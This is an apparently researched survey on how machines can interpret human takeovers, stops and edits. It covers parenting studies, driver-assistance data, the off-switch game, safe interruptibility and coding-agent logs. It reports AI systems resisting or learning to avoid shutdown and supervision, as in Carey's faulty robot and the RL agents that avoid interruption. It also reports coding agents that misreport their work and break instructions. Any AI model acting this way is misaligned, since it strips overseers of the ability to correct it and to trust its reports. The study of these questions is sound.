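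A robot would be wrong to revise its idea of what either of these owners wants. Whether a person steps in depends on what they want, how well they think the machine will do, and what waiting or acting costs them. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, MILE, has a term for each of these, but it assumes that people know fairly accurately what the robot will do. Psychologists who study parents have a model in which the person is uncertain and may be wrong.

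### When parents take over

*When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a parent watching a child try a task, such as fastening a strap. The child has a fixed chance of succeeding at each attempt. The parent can't observe this chance, so they estimate it and use Bayes' rule to lower the estimate after every failure. Before each attempt, the parent decides whether to wait or take over.

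If the child succeeds, the parent receives a reward, which covers both the fastened strap and whatever the child gains from doing it alone. Taking over always gets the strap fastened but gives a smaller reward. Each attempt also has a cost, such as lost time or frustration. The value of waiting is therefore:

value of waiting = −cost of an attempt + (chance of success × reward for success) + (chance of failure × value of what follows)

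Let the child's success be worth 1, and suppose the parent is considering one more attempt before taking over.

| Estimated chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Value of taking over | Value of one more attempt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.66 | Take over |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.75 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.74 | Wait |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.825 | Take over |

The first three parents want the same things to the same degree. The first takes over, the second waits because they have more confidence in the child, and the third waits because they are in less of a hurry. The fourth has as much confidence in the child as the second and is in the same hurry, but takes over because they care less about whether the child does it alone. An observer who sees only the two takeovers can't tell which parent doubts the child and which cares less about the child fastening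 the strap alone.

With a little algebra, the rule is to wait if:

chance of success × (reward for success − reward for taking over) > cost of an attempt

So a takeover tells the observer that the left side is smaller than the right, but not which of the quantities is responsible.

The parent's decision can also change while their preferences stay the same. Suppose the parent first estimates the child's chance of success at 50%, with only as much confidence as if they had seen one success and one failure. With the costs and rewards in the first row, they wait. After one failure the estimate falls to one third, and waiting and taking over are worth the same. After a second it falls to one quarter, and the parent takes over. A child whose real chance is 50% will fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and a child whose real chance is 20% will do so 64% of the time. How often this parent takes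 over therefore depends on the child's skill as well as on the parent.

Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents and their four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. Each child had to put on hockey clothes, which none of them had worn before, in 11 steps such as pulling on a chest guard and fastening its straps. The researchers had already timed 20 other children to find out how hard each step was. Half the parents, chosen at random, read a note saying that getting dressed teaches children skills such as problem-solving. The others read that the clothes would help the child engage with the museum. Afterwards, the parents rated their child's ability to put on clothes from 1 to 5.

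Parents took over more if they rated their child's skill low (p < 0.001), if the step was hard (p < 0.001) and if their note hadn't mentioned learning (p = 0.013). Among parents who rated their child's skill low, hard steps led to more takeovers and the learning note led to fewer. Neither made a significant difference among parents who rated it high.

The note gives the strongest evidence because it was the only one of the three that the researchers assigned at random. Parents rated their children after the task, so having just fastened most of the straps may have led a parent to give a lower rating.

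The full model reproduced these patterns, while versions without the parents' beliefs or the difficulty of the steps did not reproduce some of them. But the numbers in the fitted model are hard to take literally. For a strap that children usually fasten in 20 seconds, a parent in the model who rates their child 4 out of 5 expects a 1 in 400 chance of success each second, and the learning note multiplies the value of success by 21. Shachnai and colleagues chose the formula for beliefs and fitted the learning bonus to the data, so a less pessimistic formula would probably have led to a smaller bonus. The rewards an observer infers therefore depend on the beliefs the observer assumes people have.

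Parents' beliefs are often wrong, too. In Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *The cognitive science of caregiving* (2025), Shachnai and Leonard summarise data from more than 400 American parents, who often misjudged their child's ability and the benefits of letting the child try, and so took over unnecessarily. Parents with lower incomes also took over more, and the researchers are investigating whether these parents see the costs differently. An observer who ignored costs might conclude that they care less about independence, when waiting may be harder for them.

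In a 2021 experiment by Leonard and colleagues, children persisted less after an adult took over a task they were working on. Allyson Mackey, one of the researchers, told the education news site The 74 that the child learns "that you didn't think they could do it". This is one possible explanation, since the result is about persistence and doesn't show what the children inferred. If Mackey is right, the children treat the takeover as evidence that the adult doubts their ability. That inference would often have been correct in the hockey study, but a parent who was only in a hurry would give the same impression.

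### How far the owner trusts the robot

The mug's owner faces a similar decision. Suppose stepping in has a cost of 1 unit, and a spill would be a loss of 10 units for an owner who cares a lot about the laptop and 3 for one who cares less. The owner steps in if their expected loss from leaving the robot alone is more than 1 unit.

| | Thinks a spill is 5% likely | Thinks a spill is 20% likely | Thinks a spill is 50% likely |
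|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot | Expects to lose 0.5, so waits | Expects to lose 2, so steps in | Expects to lose 5, so steps in |
| Cares less | Expects to lose 0.15, so waits | Expects to lose 0.6, so waits | Expects to lose 1.5, so steps in |

If the robot knows that the owner thinks a spill is 20% likely, a takeover shows that the owner cares a lot about spills. If it knows only that the owner's estimate is either 5% or 50%, the same takeover shows that the estimate is 50% and gives no information about how much the owner cares. The robot could even conclude that an owner who steps in because they distrust it cares more about spills than an owner who trusts it and doesn't step in, when the opposite is true.

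Roboticists usually treat the person's confidence in the robot as *trust*, which the robot can't observe and has to estimate. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people in an online experiment cleared a table with a robot. They could let the robot pick up an object, or they could step in and put it on the tray themselves. The payoff depended on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. The researchers learned from this how the choice to step in depended on the state of the table, the robot's action and the person's current trust, and how trust changed after the robot succeeded or failed.

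*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar model to robot motion planning. It treats takeovers and the robot's successes and failures as evidence about trust, which the researchers measured on a seven-point scale. A reward learner would instead use the same takeovers to revise its estimate of what the person wants.

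In the table-clearing task, the researchers had set the payoffs, so they knew what each object was worth. A household robot doesn't know this in advance, so it must estimate trust and preferences together. It also can't assume that a good record always means fewer interventions, since Wang and colleagues found that people corrected a competent robot earlier than a weak one in most conditions.

The distinction affects what the robot should do next. If the owner pushed because they prefer a wider route, the robot should take one. If they pushed because they didn't expect the robot to avoid the laptop, showing them the planned route would help more.

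### Why drivers take back control

Driver assistance provides much larger records of takeovers outside the laboratory. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They labelled each takeover by what was happening at the time, using signals from the car and, for many takeovers, video.

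| What was happening | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The car stayed in its lane or kept following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| The driver turned off or went through a junction turn | 4,192 | 25% |
| The driver stopped for a light, a sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| The driver changed lanes or merged | 2,581 | 16% |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60% of the takeovers coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop. A driver who takes over to turn left has a preference about where to go, but may have been happy with how the car was driving. If the car treated this takeover as a penalty, it would learn to avoid something it had done correctly. The labels are approximate. When the research team relabelled 325 clips blind, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

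Wang and Zhou also examined takeovers in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. They measured *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap. They fitted a model to how people braked after takeovers and used it to predict how much looming there would have been if a person had been driving for the previous second. Takeovers were more likely when the car's looming exceeded this prediction. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for an extra 0.01 per second, which at a gap of 50 metres means closing half a metre per second faster.

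This is some evidence that drivers step in when the car brakes less than a person would. However, adding the comparison to a model that already included the current looming and closing speed improved its predictions only slightly. The evidence also doesn't show why drivers step in. A driver might brake because they want a larger gap, or because they are content with the gap but doubt that the car will brake in time. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture what any particular driver expected, and that their data can't show what would have happened without the takeover.

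Sometimes the car has the wrong information. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the recorded signals missed that vehicle, picked it up late or didn't match the video. A car that learned from such a takeover to keep a larger gap might still fail to brake for the next vehicle it didn't detect.

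For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they intervened. Seventeen people each commuted for a week in a Porsche that controlled its own speed but not the steering. After each intervention, they recorded a voice note about what they had done, the situation, their reason and what they would have preferred. They intervened 3,335 times over 4,334 kilometres, or about once every 1.7 minutes. The table gives each driver equal weight.

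| Reason for the intervention | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system wasn't designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong information from the sensors or the map | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown or other | 3.7% |

More than half the interventions happened when nothing was wrong with the car. In roughly one in six, the driver set the speed slightly above the legal limit on a straight road. In others, drivers sped up before reaching a higher limit or slowed down later for a lower one. Tastes differed a lot, and six of the 17 drivers did over 80% of the late slowing.

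A car that treated every intervention as a preference would have been wrong almost half the time. A driver might brake to take a turn more slowly, because the light was red, or because the car hadn't detected the vehicle in front. Schwager and colleagues collected the voice notes because researchers in earlier studies had found it difficult to work out the reason from the car's data alone.

Preferences would probably account for a smaller share of interventions among ordinary drivers. The participants worked for Porsche, knew the system and drove familiar routes. Schwager and colleagues chose such participants because, in earlier tests, newcomers used the system cautiously and needed to get used to it before adjusting it to their taste. This choice removed much of the doubt that might otherwise have caused interventions. The main categories also didn't include doubt, so if a driver braked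 because they weren't sure the car would slow down, the intervention could have been classified as "personal preference".

One way to test an inferred preference is to act on it and see whether the person stops intervening. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 43 people repeatedly drove the same route in a simulator. A version of the Porsche system that learned from their interventions reduced the share of time they spent intervening from 54.7% to 23.0%. Their average satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5.

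On a real road, one driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive speed limits, and explained afterwards that they wanted it to slow down later and more smoothly. Copying those four bursts of acceleration wouldn't have given them that. The software instead assumes that drivers react late and too strongly, so it starts each pedal adjustment up to three seconds earlier, then averages the driver's speeds with the car's own plan.

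The result supports the inferred preferences, but growing trust could explain part of it. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so they had more experience of how the car behaved by the time they drove the learning one. The software also learned from unintended interventions, which drivers found irritating to undo.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

So far, each explanation has assumed that people act sensibly given their beliefs and costs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without this assumption. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill at choosing, their biases and their mistakes, and the observer sees only what it produces:

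planner(reward function) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the behaviour, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner.

Suppose the owner always pushes the mug away from the laptop. They may want to keep the laptop dry and be good at choosing actions that do so. They may want coffee on the laptop and always choose the worst action for getting it there. Or they may want nothing and push mugs by reflex. Watching for longer won't show which explanation is right, because the proof holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

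Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as most people would, is not enough to dismiss the last two as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the owner who wants to ruin the laptop and always fails is about as simple as the one who wants to protect it, because the program only has to reverse both the reward function and the planner, which takes little more than two minus signs.

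The reflex explanation may be simpler than the realistic one. It needs only a description of the behaviour, while the realistic explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. One could reply that the shortest description of someone's behaviour may well consist of what they want and how they plan. Even then, the realistic explanation would only be as simple as the reflex, and the explanation that the owner always fails would be equally simple.

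The main replies add an assumption about the planner. Assuming people are Boltzmann-rational rules out the owner who always chooses the worst action. But this treats mistakes as random, and some are systematic. Evans and colleagues therefore modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them along with the person's preferences. Another method starts with a nearly Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. One could also treat apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited thinking time, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice.

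They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these *normative assumptions*. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People presumably share such assumptions already, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. A few simple ones might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

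### Telling the explanations apart

If a designer assumes that people usually intervene to get something they want, further observations can separate preferences from beliefs and costs. If the robot carries an empty mug along the same route and the owner pushes it away just as often, the owner is probably not worried about spills. The robot could also display its planned route, as the headset in Jiang and colleagues' experiment did. If the pushes stop when the owner can see that the arm will turn, they came from a wrong expectation. Putting a stop button within easy reach would show how much the effort of intervening had discouraged the owner.

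Repetition also helps, because experience should change a belief more readily than a preference. Suppose the robot takes the same route every day without spilling anything. If the owner gradually stops interfering, they probably doubted the robot at first. If they keep pushing the arm at the same point, they may dislike the route itself, although it could also be a habit. In earlier work, Schwager and colleagues found that drivers intervened consistently at particular places on their commutes, such as a few curves, but not in similar places elsewhere.

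Asking people is often easier than arranging such tests, but what people say is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. The robot has to assume that people know their reasons reasonably well and report them honestly. It may be more useful to ask what the owner expected than why they stepped in. If the owner in the earlier table says a spill seemed 20% likely, their takeover shows they care a lot about the laptop. If they say 50%, the robot still doesn't know how much they care, because an owner who cared less would also have stepped in.

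## What should a machine conclude from being stopped?

In the examples so far, the machine complied when someone stopped it and only had to work out what to learn. A more capable machine may be able to choose whether to comply, and its choice depends on what it thinks a stop means. A robot that takes a stop as a sign that its owner has seen a problem has a reason to leave the stop button working. If it instead takes the stop as a random fault that made it miss a delivery, it has a reason to prevent the next stop.

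### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a simple model. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot has one possible action. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

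Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who never errs will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does better by leaving the decision to the person, who knows whether the action is good when the robot doesn't.

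Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. When e is 0.2, waiting is worth 4, and a stop raises the probability that the action was harmful from 0.4 to about 0.73. The action then has an expected value of about −4.5, so the robot has good reason to accept the stop. When e is 0.4, a stop raises the probability of harm only to 0.5. Above that, the action would still have a positive expected value after a stop, so the stop would not give the robot reason to abandon it, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

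When e is 0.5, the person's decision is as random as a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of stop to a lightning strike. The stop gives no evidence about the action, so the robot can't gain by waiting for it.

The robot's own confidence matters just as much. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, person never errs | Value of waiting, person errs 5% of the time |
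|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if it waits and the person makes a mistake. With these stakes, waiting helps only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a Boltzmann-rational person. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, then:

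benefit of waiting = variance of the belief × sensitivity of the person's decision to the action's value − size of the expected value × chance that the person overrules the robot

Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do, so the variance is small, and the toddler's decisions would hardly depend on how well the car was driving. They conclude that the car shouldn't offer the toddler a way to switch it off.

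*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates the person's preferences with a machine-learning model. When the person sometimes errs, such a robot will leave its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can lead it to worse choices. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that the action is good, and the person errs 20% of the time. Acting is then worth 8 on average, and waiting for the person is worth 7. If the designer makes the robot believe the probability is only 0.6, it will wait and lose one unit on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

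### When obedience costs something

A stop is one kind of order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when a robot should follow orders. In their model, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot infers the person's reward weights from all the orders so far and does whatever looks best. They prove that this robot does better on average than one that follows every order if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct.

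All of the improvement comes from the orders the robot doesn't follow. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only if that order was the best one.

A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and it can do worse than if it had obeyed. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, and in the long run it still learns the right weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This helps only if the list includes the feature that matters. Bobu and colleagues found that when it doesn't, a longer list makes a person's push on a robot arm more likely to match one of the listed features by coincidence.

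Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the same action. They nearly always should if its features are right, so if they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. Overall, they advise that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

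### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, and that such a mistake can remove the robot's reason to accept being stopped.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the person knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the risky action's two possible values as 2 and 54.

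When the person tells the faulty robot to stop, the robot correctly infers that this is the second case. But because of its error, it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 in that case, so it carries on. A faulty robot meets the bad case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The person can't make up for this, because the most they can gain is 2.

Carey then has the robot obey a stop automatically, whatever it infers. The person can now ask for the safe action and press stop if the robot does something else. This strategy earns 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

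Any design can fail if its programmers make the wrong mistake, but some designs require more to be right than others. The off-switch result holds only if the robot has suitable beliefs about what the person might want and how the person makes decisions. Carey would prefer the stop to depend on a small, separate module whose code people can verify. The test that Milli and colleagues propose doesn't remove this need, because if the software records two different actions as the same one, all the robot's predictions can look correct while it keeps performing the worse action.

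An automatic stop isn't a complete answer either, since the robot may still have a reason to avoid situations where people can stop it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting a stop. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot that works properly prefer to be off. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, an idea called *utility indifference*, any slight advantage or disadvantage elsewhere decides its choice. Carey leaves this problem open.

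### When the machine has learned enough

The benefit of waiting also disappears if the robot can get the same information another way. In the first example, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would earn 6 on average, as much as by waiting for a person who never errs and 2 more than by waiting for one who errs 20% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out by making the person's decision the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the lack of another source as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a person whose stops are sufficiently rational.

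Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as a general objection. A machine may be uncertain today, but it has no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If it expects to reach that point, it may already prefer to keep running to use what it will learn. A designer can't solve this by making people's preferences impossible to learn from their behaviour, because then a stop wouldn't be informative either.

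A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that a machine that has learned the right preferences will reject only mistaken stops, as the car would with the toddler. The danger is a machine that has finished learning and is wrong. A machine with suitable starting beliefs and enough evidence shouldn't end up there, which brings us back to Carey's objection. Arbital largely agrees that if we knew how to choose starting beliefs that reliably led to the right values, the main problem would be solved. But nobody knows how to do this, and a stop is supposed to protect us in the meantime. Uncertainty can provide that protection while the machine is learning, but it can't be the only protection once it is confident.

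### When each side knows different facts

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

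| Computer's version | Running code for version 1.0 | Running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average result of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. So an assistant can do better by sometimes not asking, even when it shares the person's goals and the person never reasons badly.

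The person and the assistant both already know what the person wants here, so when the person refuses, the assistant learns only that the computer runs version 1.0. An assistant that treated the refusal as evidence about preferences would make the same mistake as a car that inferred from braking at a red light that its driver likes to drive slowly.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without making the average result worse. They also construct a case where telling the person more makes the assistant wait less often. In that case, the person learns the exact version number instead of only its first digit, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

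The remedy is for the assistant to share everything it has observed. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would always make the right decision, and always asking would be worth 2. Sharing only some of its observations may not be enough, since Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant say a little more can make it defer less. The assistant may also need to know what the person has seen. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine that infers preferences will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that it knows the person's observations and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

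### Stops that teach nothing

The opposite approach is to build a machine that draws no conclusion from a stop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two ways to do this. The designer can adjust the rewards so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, or make the machine behave as if shutdown will never happen.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out a version of this for reinforcement learning. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person still prefers the outdoor work and only wanted to keep the robot dry. RLIF's penalty for each intervention would make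 this bias worse.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if no one will ever interrupt it again. They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, not as part of the task. Whether the robot then ignores it depends on how its learning rule calculates value. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in only one term:

Q-learning: value of an action = reward + discount × value of the best next action

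Sarsa: value of an action = reward + discount × value of the next action the robot actually took

Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step. Q-learning gives stepping outside a value of 0.9, because the best next action is to carry a box. Sarsa also counts the shutdowns, so its value is 0.45, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa may not. They correct Sarsa by replacing the action the robot took with one its own policy would have chosen.

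The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action, so the interruptions can't be completely reliable from the start. It also assumes that the designer has specified the reward correctly, which is a major limitation for the questions in the earlier sections. If the mug robot's reward leaves out the laptop, the owner can stop it over the keyboard every morning, and the robot will accept each stop and take the same route the next day.

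Sometimes a machine should also plan for an interruption. If its owner switches it off at two every morning, the robot should put the mug down first. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions to future work. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) includes them in a model of drones under human supervision and adds a rule for when the supervisor hands back control.

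### Ignoring a stop and ignoring damage

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a wider range of cases in which a machine chooses one action and something makes it perform another. The cause could be a supervisor, a safety constraint or a broken motor. They found that some learning rules ignore such changes, while others adapt to them, sometimes by learning to avoid supervision.

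Langlois and Everitt show that a version of Sarsa that uses the machine's intended next action ignores overrides, just as Q-learning does. Like standard Sarsa, this version learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about a different one. That difference therefore doesn't determine whether a rule ignores overrides, though earlier researchers had suspected it did.

They tested four rules on two small simulated tasks. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the machine. In the other, the machine could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random.

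| Learning rule | What it uses to judge an action | Learned to avoid interruption | Learned to avoid the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | No |
| Sarsa, intended action | The next action the policy would choose | No | No |
| Sarsa, actual action | The next action the machine performed | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward a whole policy earns | Yes | Yes |

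No rule did what a designer would want on both tasks. A rule that ignores overrides also ignores damage to the machine, because in both cases the machine does something other than what it chose. The designer can sometimes separate the two by recording the whisky's effects as part of the world and the supervisor's overrides as changes to the machine's actions. This requires knowing in advance which changes come from a supervisor.

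### Obeying first and interpreting later

A machine that learns nothing from being stopped misses evidence about people's preferences, so it may need the same stop again and again. Interpreting stops as evidence can help it improve, but whether it accepts a stop then depends on what it infers about the person. That inference can fail if its model is wrong, if it treats the person as unreliable or if it has become too confident.

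Several recent proposals try to make a machine accept stops without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utility functions in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls this design *lexicographic*, meaning the machine considers a lower-ranked goal only when the higher-ranked ones leave it a choice. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the stop command works like an emergency stop, whose value is the same whatever task the machine is doing.

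A fixed rule like this still has to cover the case of the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the goal as complying with shutdown requests in specified circumstances. A designer could use this definition to specify in advance whose requests count, so the car wouldn't have to judge each request on its merits.

If the machine obeys automatically, people can still learn from the stop. They can read the log, ask the owner what was wrong and change the reward function before switching the machine back on. This is slower than letting the machine learn by itself, and people may misread the stop. But the machine is off while they work it out, so a misreading can't prevent that stop from taking effect.

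## What do interruptions and edits of language-model agents show?

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking steps such as running a command, changing a file or clicking a link. People can interrupt the agent, refuse a step it proposes, edit or undo its work, or finish the job themselves, though they can't push it aside as they would a robot arm.

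The software can log nearly everything the agent does, but most interventions supply only some of the four parts that would help a learner.

| What the person does | Behaviour before | Moment of stepping in | Behaviour replaced | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupts a run | In the log | The person chooses it | Mostly unknown, because the agent picks its steps as it goes | None, unless the person adds a message |
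| Refuses a proposed step | In the log | The agent chooses it by asking | The exact step | None |
| Edits the output | In the log | After the draft is complete | The draft | The edited text |
| Undoes a change | In the log | After the change | The change | The earlier version |
| Finishes by hand | In the log | The person chooses it | Mostly unknown | The person's work, if the software records it |

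An edit gives the cleanest comparison. Someone editing an email can go back to the first line, so the draft and the edited version are two answers to the same request. The mug's owner, by contrast, can only correct the arm from the position it has already reached.

### Why people interrupt coding agents

The largest set of reasons comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user switched this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

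Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic suggests that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, many of their interruptions replace refusals of proposed steps, and a learner that counted only interruptions would wrongly rate experienced users as less satisfied. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

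Anthropic had its model, Claude, sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common.

| Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

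These are Claude's guesses from the logs, because nobody asked the users. If they are roughly right, the agent had done nothing wrong in at least 19% of cases (the last three rows). Penalizing every interruption would then discourage the agent from giving people enough help to carry on alone. The second row resembles Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people tended to step in after a robot's progress had stalled. Penalizing the agent's last step would often miss the cause, because that step is whatever the agent was doing when the user lost patience.

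### What developers object to

Users mostly object after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they replied with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what such objections were about. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

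In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. It had misread the request in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. (An episode can involve several problems.)

Many of these objections add little to what the agent could already know about the developer's preferences. If a developer asks for a small change and gets a large one, the preference was already in the original request. The agent needs to get better at following instructions, which is different from learning what this developer likes.

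The objection is more informative when the request left something open. In one case, a developer who wanted separate pages to click through asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. Tang and colleagues traced about 15% of episodes to unclear or incomplete instructions and couldn't determine the cause of another 27%.

Conversations also leave out fixes that developers make without mentioning them. Baumann and colleagues could see some of these fixes because they linked each session to the code that the developer eventually saved. Of the code that agents produced, 59% survived. Users deleted about 30% and directly rewrote only about 3%, while the agents replaced most of the rest. A deletion gives the learner much the same information as a stop. Some deletions may not be rejections, because the code may have been a temporary test that was no longer needed.

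### Refusals and their conditions

A refused step fits the constraint reading well, but the constraint may be temporary. For example, a developer who won't let the agent save a change to the project's history may just want to check it first.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to recover such conditions from recorded sessions. A language model lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to make each request. The software then uses this list to simulate the user working with a new agent. If the original user objected because the agent saved too early, the simulated user should object only if the new agent does the same.

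To test this, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. They scored each replay by how much of the work the agent completed and how many messages the user had to send. The version that avoided the actions won 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With a simulator that followed a script of the user's original messages, it won 56%, which was not significantly better than chance.

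Because the lists came from the same sessions as the objections, this doesn't show that the method can predict new objections. In about half the replays, the simulated user also asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

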